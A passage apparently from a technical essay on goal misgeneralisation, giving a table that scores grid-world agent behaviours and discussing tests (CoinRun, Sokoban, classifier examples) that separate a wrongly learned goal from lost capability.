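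| Behaviour | As an agent | As a device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in the training grid | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old position after it moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever both are | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly puts the agent that has the wrong goal in the same group as the successful agents. But it requires a list of possible goals, which is easy to write when the goals are squares on a grid and very hard to write for a language model. Rajcic and Søgaard's objection therefore also applies to this test.

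In larger environments, researchers can look for the same difference informally by blocking an agent's usual route or starting it somewhere new. An agent with a wrong goal should reach the same wrong place by another route, while an agent that memorised a sequence of moves should fail. If researchers can read a plan inside the network, editing that plan should make the agent go somewhere else competently, as it did in Sokoban.

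These tests need a series of actions, so they can't be applied to a single label. Langosco and colleagues note that lost ability and a wrong goal are hard to separate in supervised learning. The distinction is clearer in reinforcement learning, where ability roughly means understanding how the environment works and the goal roughly means understanding what it rewards. Researchers can still test whether a classifier's mistakes follow a rule. If it calls every animal in snow a wolf, changing the background should change its answer predictably, much as moving the coin did for the agent. If researchers retrain the same design from new random weights and its answer to a patch of static changes, the answer probably reflects an accident of one network.

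The two kinds of failure also respond differently to new data. The CoinRun agent had learned one wrong rule, and placing the coin at random in a few levels was enough to contradict it. New fooling images still fooled the digit classifier after 15 rounds of training on earlier ones, probably because it had no single wrong rule for the training to correct.
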